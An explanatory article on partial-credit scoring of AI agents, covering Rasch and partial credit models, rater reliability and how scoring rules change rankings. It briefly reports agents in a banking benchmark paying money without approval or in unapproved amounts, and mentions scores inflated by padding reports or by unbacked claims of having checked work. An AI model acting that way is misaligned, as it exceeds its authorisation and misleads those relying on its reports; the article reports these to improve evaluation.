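# Partial-credit scoring of AI systems: item response models, rater reliability and rubric gaming

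## What a graded score is meant to measure

Partial-credit scoring gives an AI system points for the parts of a task that it gets right, whereas pass-or-fail scoring gives a point only for a finished task. Many benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems) now use partial credit because pass-or-fail scoring gives the same score to a system that nearly finished a long task and one that never got started. The tools for interpreting partial-credit scores come from psychometrics, the statistics of educational and psychological tests.

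An agent is a language model that uses tools such as a file system or a browser. Suppose someone gives an agent a spreadsheet of sales records and asks for a report. A grader checks five requirements: no duplicate rows, a single currency, correct monthly totals, a chart that matches the totals, and a summary that names the largest change. The agent meets the first three and scores 3 out of 5.

Strictly, the score of 3 describes one grader's judgment of one report from one run. People who consult a benchmark usually want to know how well the agent would do on other reports, or on data work in general, and inferring that from the score needs an argument. Jo and Wilson (2025) make the general point in *Position* that a benchmark score is an inference, and that reading it as evidence of capability assumes a theory of what capability at the task means. The score also doesn't show which requirements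 the agent met. A second agent could get a 3 by using a single currency, charting the wrong totals faithfully and writing a decent summary, but nobody who needed the totals would consider the two reports equally good.

### The table of scores

Any benchmark result comes from a table of scores. In its simplest form, each row is a system, each column is a task, and each cell holds that system's score on that task. The *system* is the AI model together with its prompt and tools. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement, explains why the tools are included. On agent benchmarks, the software around the model contributes substantially to performance, so an ability estimated from those scores partly reflects that software.

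A *response* is what the system produces on one attempt at one task, which may be an answer, a file or a record of actions. A *criterion* is one checkable requirement within a task, such as correct monthly totals, and the *rubric* is the list of criteria with their weights. A *rater* is any human or model that assigns scores, and a *judge* is a language model acting as a rater.

Suppose ten systems attempt 50 tasks three times each, and two raters score every response on five criteria. That produces 15,000 marks, which a leaderboard typically reduces to ten averages. The tasks, raters and repeated attempts are what psychometricians call *facets*, meaning sources of score variation that a study lets vary. A study with one rater and one attempt per task also produces ten averages, but its data can't be used to estimate how much they would change with another rater or another attempt.

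Real tables also have missing scores. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that adds problems over time. Its table of 72 models by 1,055 problems is 88.8% full because older models were tested only on the earlier problems. A plain average then compares models that were tested on different sets of problems.

Educational testers faced this difficulty long ago with pupils who sat different versions of a test, and they developed item response theory to deal with it. An *item* is whatever the test-taker responds to, usually a question or task, and an item response model estimates both the difficulty of each item and the ability of each test-taker. AI researchers adopted the theory partly for the same reason and partly to save money. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted such models to 192 language models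 on eight safety benchmarks and found that, for several of the benchmarks, roughly ten well-chosen questions could replace the full set, a saving of 97 to 99%. Item response models may also help when strong systems bunch together at the top. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) points out that accuracy treats all items equally. An ability estimate accounts for their difficulty, so it may keep separating strong models for longer.

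Jo and Wilson have reservations about applying the classical models, developed for people, to machines. These models treat a test-taker's errors as random, but a language model's errors can shift systematically with the phrasing of a question, the sampling settings or the surrounding context. More data of the same kind will not average out such errors.

### The Rasch model

The simplest item response model is the one that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It covers answers that are either right or wrong. Each system has one number, its *ability*, each task has one number, its *difficulty*, and the probability of success depends only on the gap between them:

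P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

If a system has an ability of 1 and a task has a difficulty of 0, the gap between them (ability minus difficulty) is 1, and the probability of success is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 0.73. On a task of difficulty 2, the gap is −1 and the probability falls to 0.27. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is exactly 0.50.

The unit on both scales is the *logit*, the logarithm of the odds. A 0.73 chance of success means odds of 0.73 to 0.27, or about 2.72 to 1. The natural logarithm of 2.72 is 1, the gap used in the formula. Each extra logit of ability therefore multiplies the odds of success by 2.72 on every task. The same step adds less to the probability as success becomes more certain, raising it from 0.50 to 0.73, then to 0.88, then to 0.95.

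A second system, with an ability of 0, succeeds half the time on the easier task and 12% of the time on the harder one. The first system leads by 23 percentage points on the easier task and 15 on the harder one, but its odds of success are 2.72 times as high on both, because task difficulty cancels out of the comparison. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* derives this property and explains that, if the model fits, researchers can compare systems that attempted different tasks, as long as the tasks' difficulties are known on a common scale. The zero point of that scale is a convention, so only differences between values are meaningful, and a system at 2 logits is not twice as able as one at 1.

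Ability and difficulty cannot be observed directly, so a fitting program estimates them by finding the values that make the observed table of passes and failures most probable. Running each system on each task several times, as *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) does, helps separate an unlucky run from a task that suits that particular system badly. A single attempt cannot distinguish the two, and the second is a departure from the model. Repetition is an advantage over human testing, where a pupil's first attempt at a question affects later attempts.

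Under the Rasch model, the number of tasks a system passed contains everything the table can contribute about its ability, so which tasks it passed adds nothing. Anyone who ranks systems by average score relies on something like this strong assumption, usually without saying so. It fails in the safety data of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who gave each item a second number, its *discrimination*, which describes how sharply the probability of success rises with ability. The fitted values varied by roughly a factor of ten within each of the eight benchmarks, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all of them. Two systems with the same number of passes can therefore have different estimated abilities, depending on which items they failed. The data were single replies to single prompts, so it remains open how well such models would fit multi-step agent tasks.

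The Rasch formula handles only pass or fail, so it can't directly use the agent's score of 3 out of 5. An evaluator could set the pass mark at 5 and record a failure, but this loses the information that the agent met three criteria. Treating the five criteria as five small tasks keeps that information, but the model assumes that, for a given ability and difficulty, success on one item doesn't affect the probability of success on another. Criteria that concern the same report will often break that assumption. For example, an agent that leaves the duplicate rows in will probably also get the monthly totals wrong. Partial-credit models avoid both problems by treating the 3 as one grade on an ordered scale. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, such models are less common in current AI evaluation than models for right-or-wrong scores.

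### Three meanings of theta

Papers in this field use the Greek letter θ (theta) for whatever quantity they estimate. Because their formulas look nearly identical, it is easy to apply a finding about one quantity to another for which it is irrelevant.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use θ for a system's ability, but what counts as ability depends on the benchmark. On a benchmark of harmful requests, the "correct" answer is generally a refusal. On OR-Bench-Hard, whose requests look harmful but aren't, it is a helpful reply. Systems with a high θ on OR-Bench-Hard tended to have a low θ on two of the refusal benchmarks, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) also uses θ for systems, but gives each item an easiness where most papers give a difficulty, so the sign of the item's number flips.

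Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use θ for the *quality* of a single response. They had seven models judge summaries, dialogue, chat answers and images. Each judge worked from four versions of the same instructions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. The four versions take the place of test questions, and the response being judged takes the place of the pupil. Choi and colleagues describe θ as the genuine quality of the response. This overstates what θ measures, because each fit uses only one judge's ratings, so θ reflects whatever the four sets of ratings have in common, including any bias peculiar to that judge. *AGORA* (2026) also attaches θ to the judged item but pools several judges, each with its own discrimination and its own cut-off points between grades.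 Pooling dilutes a bias peculiar to one judge but doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share.

The θ in Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, is the skill of a grader. Seventeen language models sorted students' answers to science questions into five categories, and a model scored 1 whenever its category matched the experts'. The items are the students' answers, and "difficulty" means difficulty of grading. A blank-minded answer may be very bad and very easy to grade. On the fifth of the answers that were hardest to grade in SciEntsBank, one of the two datasets, the sturdiest of the compared models, Gemma-3-12B, matched the experts 16.6% of the time. On hard answers the models also drifted towards the label for partly correct work, which ought to worry anyone who uses a model to award partial credit.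 (All seventeen were small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, so the accuracy figures say little about the largest judges.)

A study of one of these quantities is not evidence about another. Cong and colleagues split the students' answers randomly into halves and estimated grading skill separately on each. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.99 or above. This shows that the differences between the graders are stable, but not that the students' marks are, much less the students' knowledge. Similarly, a judge might give the sales report the same quality estimate however the judge's instructions are worded, and the agent that wrote it might still fail on the next report.

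### Reliability, agreement and validity

People frequently confuse the three terms that describe how far a score can be trusted. Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues (2026) observe in *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* that even specialists often use the first two interchangeably.

*Agreement* is how often, or how closely, raters give the same score to the same response. *Reliability* is the share of the variance in scores that reflects stable differences between the things measured:

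reliability = variance of stable differences / (variance of stable differences + variance of error)

*Validity* is the question whether those stable differences are differences in the trait that the test claims to measure.

A rubric for data analysis could award one point for every 200 words. If four systems submitted reports of 200, 400, 600 and 800 words, every rater would give them 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. The raters would agree perfectly, and reliability would also be perfect because all of the variance in scores would be between reports and none between raters. But the scores wouldn't measure the quality of the analysis, since the 800-word report could have every total wrong and still score highest.

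Small changes to the example show how agreement and reliability can differ. If one of two raters is more severe and gives 0, 1, 2 and 3 where the other gives 1, 2, 3 and 4, they never award the same score but still put the reports in the same order. If only the order matters, reliability is still 1. If the level matters too, the difference in severity counts as error. The variance between reports is 1.67 and the variance between raters is 0.50, so the reliability of a single rating falls to 1.67 / 2.17, or 0.77. If instead all four reports run to 600 words and both raters count correctly, every score is a 3 and agreement is complete. But there are then no differences between the reports to measure, and the reliability formula gives zero divided by zero.

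The definition of a *true score* helps explain why the length rubric is so reliable. In classical test theory, an observed score is a true score plus error. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, explain that the true score is the average over many repetitions of the same measurement procedure, not the score the response deserves, and that the investigator decides what may vary between repetitions. If fresh raters repeat the word count many times, the 800-word report averages 4, so its true score is 4. That true score includes the preference for length, so no reliability coefficient will count the preference as error. Lee and Harris class such systematic influences, including rater bias, as threats to validity that rarely play any part in estimating reliability.

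A good fit to the Rasch model would not show that the rubric is valid either. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a coding benchmark whose problems had leaked onto the web. Scores on it can have exactly the structure that the model requires and still measure memorisation.

Researchers disagree about how much evidence validity needs, and of what kind. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, follow the Dutch psychometrician Denny Borsboom, who holds that a test is valid if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. By that definition, the length rubric is a valid measure of length but not of analysis, even if good analysts happen to write longer reports. In the older tradition of Lee Cronbach and Samuel Messick, validity is established by accumulating evidence, so a correlation between length and good analysis would count as some evidence of validity.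 Borsboom's stricter condition has a practical advantage for AI systems, because the correlation may hold among systems that were not trained on the rubric but can disappear once a developer trains a system on it. Padding a report is much easier than getting the totals right.

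## Ways of giving credit for unfinished tasks

After a rater decides which criteria a response meets, a scoring rule turns those verdicts into a score. Benchmark designers use different rules, and the same verdicts can produce a score of 0.7 under one rule and zero under another.

### Counting checkpoints and subtasks

The simplest rule is to count. Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, use it for DeepRed, a benchmark of ten capture-the-flag challenges. These are security exercises in which an agent breaks into a prepared computer to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Each challenge has an ordered list of checkpoints, such as identifying a service, recovering a password and gaining administrator rights. Every checkpoint is pass or fail, and the score is the number of passes:

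score = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_K, where c_k is 1 if the agent reaches checkpoint k and 0 if it doesn't

In preliminary tests no agent captured the final flag on any of the ten challenges, so pass-or-fail scoring would have given them all zero. Counting checkpoints separated the ten models in the main study, whose average completion ran from 5% to 35%. (The study capped the price of the models, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the 35% says little about what agents can do today.)

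Al-Kaswan and colleagues took the checkpoints from public write-ups of how to solve each challenge. Each list describes one route to the flag, so an agent that found another route could solve the challenge and still miss checkpoints. The researchers used challenges with a single solution path, and recommend a separate list for each path when a challenge has several. Because the checkpoints are in order, they also depend on one another, which is a problem for item response models.

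MemoryArena uses a fraction instead of a sum. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks*, built it from tasks whose parts depend on earlier parts, such as buying a camera and later a lens that fits it. For each task they calculate

progress score = subtasks passed / subtasks in the task

and average the result over tasks. On the shopping tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a progress score of 0.79 but completed only 12% of the bundles. On the group travel tasks even the progress score was close to zero for every system, because a subtask there is a whole itinerary of 30 slots and one wrong slot fails it. He and colleagues therefore went down a level:

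soft progress score = average over subtasks of (constraints met / constraints in the subtask)

Gemini 3 Flash completed none of the travel tasks, and the same itineraries received a progress score of 0.01 and a soft progress score of 0.62.

Full success can be a more lenient measure than partial progress. MemoryArena counts a web-search task as a success if the answer to the last subtask is right, regardless of the results on earlier subtasks. Agents using the memory system Mem0 had a success rate of 0.24 on these tasks but a progress score of only 0.09.

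The choice of level is most explicit in KNOWS, a benchmark of 110 tasks in which an agent researches a subject on the web and produces a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, group the criteria for each task, about 25 on average, into checkpoints. (So a checkpoint in KNOWS is a group of criteria, whereas in DeepRed it is a single one.) They report four scores:

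- success rate = 1 if the response meets every criterion, otherwise 0
- average successful checkpoints = checkpoints with every criterion met / all checkpoints
- average checkpoint fraction = average over checkpoints of (criteria met / criteria in the checkpoint)
- step fraction = criteria met / all criteria in the task

The last two measures differ only in weighting. The step fraction counts a checkpoint with eight criteria twice as much as one with four, while the average checkpoint fraction counts them equally. Averaged over all tasks, the best agent, Perplexity's Comet browser, scored 2.7%, 35.4%, 70.0% and 64.7% on the four measures. Someone could cite this study to claim either that agents do about two thirds of the work or that they almost never finish.

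### Weights, gates and penalties

Plain counting gives a missing axis label the same importance as a wrong total. The obvious remedy is to weight the criteria:

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

With weighted scoring, a response can fail at something essential and still earn most of the credit. If correct totals carry 30% of the weight, for example, a report with wrong totals can still score 0.70. A *gate* prevents this by setting the score to zero whenever the response fails a mandatory criterion.

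*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) combines the two. It has 50 tasks in which agents do the work of staff at simulated banks. On the 25 single-turn tasks, where the agent gets one assignment and no further instructions, the score is the weighted fraction of criteria met, or zero if the response fails a gate. Every single-turn task has gates for making the correct main decision and completing the required actions. These together carry 50 to 60% of the weight, so a response scores either zero or at least 0.5.

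One task shows the kind of error a gate can catch. The agent has to divide a partnership's assets, including $40,000 in cash, among three partners. Fifteen of the 32 attempts paid out exactly $40,000 but left an unpaid $275 debt out of the calculation, which gave one partner $165 too much at the expense of the other two. Rupawalla traces one of these attempts, which scored zero even though it used the right asset values, its payments added up and it included the paperwork.

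Gates are harder to defend when the task is a matter of degree. Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *PPT-EVAL*, object to the rule in Mind2Web 2, an earlier benchmark for web research, which they call gate-then-average. As they describe it, the rubric is a tree in which each criterion can have sub-criteria, some critical and some not. If any critical sub-criterion scores 0, so does the criterion above it. If all the critical ones score 1, the criterion above gets the average of the non-critical ones. (Read literally, this also gives zero to a response that meets every critical requirement and none of the secondary ones, which can hardly be the intention.)

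PPT-Eval tests agents on editing PowerPoint files, where Gandhi and colleagues found that gate-then-average often wiped out real progress. One task asked for an extra processor in a diagram. The agent drew the new circle, put it in the wrong place and didn't update a related diagram, and the rule would have given it nothing. They use this formula instead:

score = max(0, C − λ(1 − N)), with λ = 0.3

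C is the average score on the critical sub-criteria, and N is the average on the non-critical ones. Non-critical faults can lower the score by at most 0.3. Meeting non-critical sub-criteria earns no credit by itself, so an agent that improves a slide's appearance without doing the task gets zero. The 0.3 is a judgment, and another evaluator could reasonably choose 0.1 or 0.5.

### One report under four rules

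A longer rubric for the sales report could have ten criteria in four checkpoints. The data must have no duplicate rows and use a single currency. The totals must be correct for each of four regions. The chart must have labelled axes and match the totals. The summary must fit on a page and name the largest change. Only the six criteria on data and totals are critical.

Suppose a response meets both data criteria, gets three of the four regional totals right, labels the axes and keeps the summary to a page, but fails the other three criteria. The last column of the table shows what its score would be if the fourth total were also right and nothing else changed.

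| Rule | Calculation | Score | Score with the fourth total right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step fraction | 7/10 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Average successful checkpoints | 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Penalty rule, λ = 0.3 | 5/6 − 0.3 × (1 − 2/4) | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Gate-then-average | a critical criterion fails | 0 | 0.50 |

The step fraction and the penalty rule give this response nearly the same score, but only by coincidence. Correcting one total raises the score by 0.10 under the step fraction, 0.17 under the penalty rule and 0.50 under the gate. A developer trying to raise an agent's score would work on different faults depending on which rule the benchmark used.

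### When the rule changes the ranking

The choice of scoring rule can change how systems rank. In Bank-World's single-turn results, each model made eight attempts at each of the 25 tasks, or 200 attempts in all. Gemini 4 Argon had a higher mean reward (the average score, partial credit included) than Claude Opus 5.5, 0.513 against 0.438, but it earned full marks on fewer of its attempts, 38.5% against 42.0%.

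The score counts explain the reversal. Gemini had 77 full passes, 28 partial scores and 95 zeros, while Opus had 84 full passes, 4 partial scores and 112 zeros. The means imply that partial scores averaged about 0.9 for both models, so Gemini's lead on mean reward comes entirely from its 24 extra near misses. These would be useful to someone who can easily finish the work, but would count as failures if it had to run unattended.

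The data don't establish which model is better on either measure. The 95% intervals for mean reward overlap heavily, at 0.363 to 0.662 for Gemini and 0.282 to 0.596 for Opus. The intervals for full passes do too, at 25.5 to 52.0% for Gemini and 26.5 to 58.0% for Opus. Rupawalla also compared the models pairwise, correcting for the number of comparisons, and the data supported neither difference between Gemini and Opus. The example therefore illustrates how a reversal can arise, but the reversal might not recur on a new set of banking tasks.

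Rankings on other benchmarks can also reverse depending on the measure. On MemoryArena's travel tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat Gemini 3 Flash on the progress score (0.06 against 0.01) but lost to it on the soft version of that score (0.44 against 0.62). On PPT-Eval's 30 hard tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a higher success rate when it worked through the on-screen interface than when it edited files with code (35% against 30%, a difference of one or two tasks), but its average score was lower (0.48 against 0.61).

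### Are the steps equal?

A step fraction gives equal credit for each criterion a response meets. Vietnam's school-leaving examination deliberately gives more credit for each successive correct answer in Part II, which most subjects have included since 2025. Each Part II question consists of four true-or-false statements, and a candidate who judges 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of them correctly gets 0, 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 or 1.00 points. The first correct judgement therefore adds 0.10 points, while the fourth adds 0.50.

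Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap*, marked eight models by the official rules on 632 items from 21 exams, and compared the Part II marks with proportional credit of 0.25 per statement:

shortfall = average over Part II questions of (0.25 × statements correct − official mark)

The official marks were 0.020 to 0.159 points per question lower than proportional credit. Some shortfall was expected because the official scale never gives more than proportional credit, but its size is informative because it depends on how a model's mistakes are spread across questions. Compared with proportional credit, a model loses nothing on a question it gets entirely right or entirely wrong, and 0.25 points on a question where it gets two or three statements right.

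On the 2026 Biology exam, Qwen3.5-27B judged 11 of 16 statements correctly. Nguyen and colleagues also got 11 right by giving the same pattern of answers to every question without reading it. Proportional credit would have given both 2.75 points, but under the official marks the model earned 1.75 and the fixed pattern earned 2.35. The model got 3, 2, 3 and 3 statements right on the four questions, while the fixed pattern got 2, 4, 1 and 4. On the 2025 History exam, switching from proportional to official marks moved Qwen3.5-27B from the 90th to the 77th percentile of 481,293 candidates.

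One argument for the steep scale is that it gives less credit for guessing. A candidate who tosses a coin for each statement averages two correct answers and would average 0.50 points under proportional credit, compared with about 0.31 under the official scale. Nguyen and colleagues also argue that an institution shouldn't reward knowledge it can't rely on. Both arguments support a steep scale, but neither justifies the specific values of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.50, and the blind pattern's win in Biology shows that rewarding clusters of correct answers can also reward luck.

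Giving every step equal credit also needs a justification, and it seldom gets one. Steps might be equal in difficulty, in usefulness to the person who wanted the work, or in their share of the labour, and steps that are equal in one sense can easily be unequal in another. In DeepRed, each checkpoint adds one point, but agents made most of their progress in the first 20 of up to 60 actions and then tended to get lost, which suggests that the later checkpoints are much harder than the early ones. This difference need not matter if the score is meant to describe usefulness, but equal points would then require an argument that finding a password is as useful as taking control of the machine.

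An average score depends more than a ranking of single responses does on the assumption that equal differences in score represent equal differences in performance. If a system's score rises from 0.2 to 0.4 on one task and falls from 1.0 to 0.8 on another, its average stays the same, which makes sense only if the evaluator considers the two changes equally large.

PPT-Eval offers a partial check of rubric scores. Gandhi and colleagues asked people to produce solutions to 30 tasks at four levels of completion, then checked whether each score fell in the range expected for its level. It did for all the attempts with no progress, 44% of those with some progress (expected to score above 0 and below 0.5), 62% of those with significant progress (at least 0.5 but less than 1) and 89% of the perfect ones. The scores put the attempts in roughly the right order (Kendall's tau, a rank correlation with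 a maximum of 1, was 0.77), but they were least accurate for partly finished attempts, which are the ones partial credit is meant for.

### Tying the criteria to the task text

All of these rules start from existing criteria, and writing good criteria takes a lot of work. Gill and colleagues put the expert work for each KNOWS task, including its scoring program, at 9 to 18 hours. Language models can write rubrics much faster, but they may leave out requirements or add ones that are not in the task.

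Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, try to control this by making every criterion traceable. A language model reads the task instruction and the benchmark's official test program, and writes a checklist before it has seen any agent's attempt. Each criterion must quote from the instruction word for word. A script rejects any criterion whose quotation isn't in the instruction or that refers to an official test that doesn't exist. The procedure produced 713 criteria for 87 tasks.

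A second language model, the judge, then reads the log of an attempt and answers yes, no or *abstain* for each criterion. Only tool outputs and file contents that appear in the log count as evidence, so an agent can't earn credit by announcing that it has checked the totals. The judge abstains when the log doesn't settle the matter, and abstentions leave the denominator:

score = yes / (yes + no)

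Qin and colleagues exclude abstentions from the score, so three yeses, one no and one abstention give 3/4, or 0.75. Counting the abstention as a failure would give 0.60. Their rule avoids penalizing an agent for a gap in the log, but a high score can rest on very few criteria. They therefore also report the share of criteria that the judge could decide, here 0.80, and a score called Perfect, which is 1 only if the judge did not answer no on any criterion.

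A log can also look complete when the saved file is wrong. In one attempt, the judge found evidence for all nine criteria, but the file failed the official test. For such cases, Qin and colleagues have a second version of the score that counts the official result as an extra criterion, so this attempt scores 9/10.

The evidence that the method improves on a single overall rating is encouraging but thin. Qin and colleagues measured how often a successful attempt scored higher than a failed one, counting ties as half, and got 0.689 for checklists and 0.619 when the same judge gave one overall score. Their estimate of the paired difference is 0.056, with a 95% interval from −0.002 to 0.118, which just includes zero. Five human annotators compared attempts at the same task, across 96 attempts at 12 tasks, and agreed with the checklist's ordering 73% of the time and with the overall score's 61%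 of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, the judge abstained on 42% of criteria, and 58 of 74 pairs of a successful and a failed attempt got identical scores. Quoting the instruction also guarantees only that the instruction mentions the requirement. A checklist grounded in the instruction will miss requirements that people leave unstated, and they leave many unstated when they ask for something like a sales report.

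### All or nothing?

The case for all-or-nothing scoring is that people usually want a finished product. Gill and colleagues show a slide deck Comet made that scored 0.54 on average checkpoint fraction and 0.59 on step fraction, even though it is a visual mess that nobody could present. The stricter average of successful checkpoints was 0.14, which is much closer to how useful the deck was to the person who asked for it. The parts of a slide deck have little value until they work together, and a sum of separate verdicts can't represent that.

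Some failures also do harm that other merits can't offset. In nine Bank-World tasks that Rupawalla audited, agents paid money without approval, or paid an amount other than the one approved, in 41 attempts, all of which scored zero. It would be strange to give such an attempt 0.8 because the covering email was accurate. A success rate is also easy to interpret as the share of tasks that the system completed, whereas readers can't interpret an average partial score of 0.57 without reading the rubric.

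But all-or-nothing scoring is only as good as its least important criterion. If a judge wrongly fails 3% of the criteria that a response meets, and the errors are independent, a flawless response with 25 criteria gets full marks only 47% of the time. Pass-or-fail scores also miss any change short of the finish. Qin and colleagues compared attempts with and without written instructions for a skill. In 879 pairs both attempts failed the official test, and the checklist score rose by more than 0.10 in 21% of these and fell by as much in 19%. (Two runs of the same agent will differ by chance too, so these near-equal figures don't show that the instructions caused the changes.)

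I think partial credit is easiest to justify when the finished parts are useful alone, or when a person can see what is missing and supply it. A sales report with correct totals and no chart is a good start. A report with one wrong total in an otherwise polished table may take more time than it saves, because someone has to find the error first. A gate on the totals distinguishes these two cases, unlike a plain count. Rupawalla reports mean reward, full passes, and the number of zero, partial and full scores for each model. These figures require no extra grading and let a reader who disagrees with the weights see how much the results depend on them.

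## Item response models for partial credit

The Rasch model gives only the probability of a pass, but a task scored 0, 1, 2 or 3 needs a probability for each score, and the four must add up to 1. Masters (1982), in *A Rasch Model for Partial Credit Scoring*, obtained them by applying the Rasch formula to two neighbouring scores at a time. His *partial credit model* lets each task have its own number of score levels, which suits rubrics of different lengths.

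### From neighbouring scores to probabilities

Take only the attempts that scored either x or x − 1, and count x as a pass and x − 1 as a failure. The partial credit model assumes that the Rasch formula holds among these attempts, with a *threshold* in place of the difficulty:

log[P(x) / P(x − 1)] = ability − threshold x

A task scored 0 to 3 has three thresholds, t₁, t₂ and t₃. Each equation gives one probability as a multiple of the one below it, so all of them are multiples of P(0):

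- P(1) = P(0) × exp(ability − t₁)
- P(2) = P(0) × exp(2 × ability − t₁ − t₂)
- P(3) = P(0) × exp(3 × ability − t₁ − t₂ − t₃)

The four probabilities add up to 1, so P(0) equals 1 divided by the sum of 1 and the three exponentials. If the top score is 1, only the first line remains and the model is the ordinary Rasch model.

Suppose the thresholds are −1, 0.5 and 2. For a system with an ability of 0.5, the exponents are 1.5, 1.5 and 0, and the exponentials are 4.48, 4.48 and 1. Their sum, plus 1 for the score of 0, is 10.96. Dividing each of the four terms by 10.96 gives the first row of this table.

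| Ability | P(0) | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 1.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 2.09 |

The expected score is the average over many attempts, here 0.41 × 1 + 0.41 × 2 + 0.09 × 3, or 1.50. A threshold is the ability at which two neighbouring scores are equally probable. Scores of 1 and 2 are equally probable at an ability of 0.5, and scores of 2 and 3 at an ability of 2, so 2 is the most probable score between those abilities. A threshold differs from the ability that gives an even chance of reaching a score. At an ability of 2, for example, scores of 2 and 3 each have a probability of 0.45, so the chance of a 3 is below one half.

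### Why thresholds are not steps

Masters originally motivated the model with a task that a person solves in steps, where the score is the number of steps completed. Even for such a task, the second threshold is not the difficulty of the second step, as *Some Considerations on the Partial Credit Model* (Verhelst and Verstralen, 2008) shows with an example. Students add 1/2 and 0.25, divide the result by 0.03, and then carry out a third operation. In one version of the problem the third operation is a square root, and in another it is an integral that almost no 15-year-old could solve. The table gives made-up but plausible probabilities for students at one ability level.

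| Third step | P(0) | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | Odds of 2 against 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Square root | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 1 to 3 |
| Integral | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 1 to 1 |

In both versions, 45% of the students complete the second step. But the log odds of a 2 against a 1 rise from −1.10 to 0, because the students who would have scored 3 now score 2. The second threshold therefore falls by 1.10 logits, even though the second step is the same.

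Masters (2001), in *The Key to Objective Measurement*, compares the model's assumption to one from transport research, that a traveller's odds of choosing the car over the bus don't depend on whether there is also a train. Tasks whose steps are done in order violate this assumption, because a harder third step leaves more attempts with a score of 2. A low second threshold on an agent benchmark may therefore mean that the second part of the task is easy or that the third is very hard.

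The *sequential model* does describe steps. Tutz (2018), in *On the Construction of Adjacent Categories Latent Trait Models from Binary Variables*, distinguishes it sharply from the partial credit model. He had proposed it in 1990, and other researchers arrived at the same idea independently. It applies the Rasch formula to the chance of completing the next step, given that the system has completed all the earlier ones:

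P(score above x, given a score of at least x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty of step x + 1)))

If the three steps have difficulties of −1, 0.5 and 2, a system with an ability of 0.5 has a 0.82 chance of completing the first. If it does, it has a 0.50 chance of completing the second, and if it completes that too, a 0.18 chance of completing the third. Its probability of scoring 3 is the product of these probabilities, 0.07. The model would suit benchmarks such as DeepRed, at least where an agent can't reach a checkpoint without passing the previous one. However, an agent that stops after the first step provides no evidence about the difficulty of the third, so difficulty estimates for late steps rest on the few agents that reached them.

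### Criteria that depend on one another

The partial credit model is better suited to scores that count how many criteria were met than to scores for completing a sequence of steps. The criteria need not be independent, and criteria for a single report seldom are.

Suppose a rubric has two criteria, removing duplicate rows and getting the totals right, and both have a difficulty of 0. There are two ways to score 1 and one way to score 2, so if the criteria are independent, the odds of a 1 against a 0 are 2 × exp(ability), and the odds of a 2 against a 1 are exp(ability) / 2. The thresholds are −0.69 and 0.69. Suppose instead that removing the duplicates multiplies the odds of correct totals by 6. The odds of a 2 against a 1 also rise by a factor of 6, so the second threshold drops by log 6, or 1.79, to −1.10. The first threshold does not change.

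The dependence between the criteria changes a threshold but not the form of the model. Verhelst and Verstralen prove that the form stays the same for any number of criteria and for complicated patterns of dependence, so an evaluator can fit the model to the totals without knowing how the criteria affect one another. The scores on different tasks must still be independent for systems of the same ability.

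The proof covers dependence that multiplies the odds by the same factor at every level of ability. It does not cover a rubric that lists one requirement twice. Every response then scores 0 or 2, and one extra logit of ability adds one logit to the log odds of a 2 against a 0, as it would for any single requirement. The partial credit model assumes that it adds two. If the other tasks have no such repetition, the model will give the doubled requirement too much weight when estimating ability.

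### Disordered thresholds

Swapping the last two thresholds of the earlier task gives −1, 2 and 0.5. A score of 2 is then more probable than a 1 only at abilities above 2, and more probable than a 3 only at abilities below 0.5. No ability meets both conditions, so 2 is never the most probable score, and its probability peaks at about 0.18. The most probable score is 1 for abilities between −1 and 1.25, and 3 for all higher abilities.

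Psychometricians call such thresholds *disordered* and disagree considerably about them, as Adams, Wu and Wilson (2012) describe in *The Rasch Rating Model and the Disordered Threshold Controversy*. David Andrich, whose rating scale model Masters extended, argues that the thresholds should be ordered if the model is to make sense. Intuitively, a 3 should require more than a 2. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) found disordered thresholds in ratings by language models and also take such thresholds as a sign that a rating scale isn't working properly. The usual remedy is to merge neighbouring scores, such as 1 and 2, and fit the model again.

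Tutz replies that the model can be derived without requiring the thresholds to be in order. Each threshold compares only two scores, so the one between 2 and 3 can be lower than the one between 1 and 2. Higher ability still leads to higher expected scores. According to *Andrich Thresholds*, a page from the Rasch software Winsteps, disordered thresholds don't cause misfit or harm ability estimates, and merging scores makes those estimates less precise. The reason to merge scores is to make the results easier to explain.

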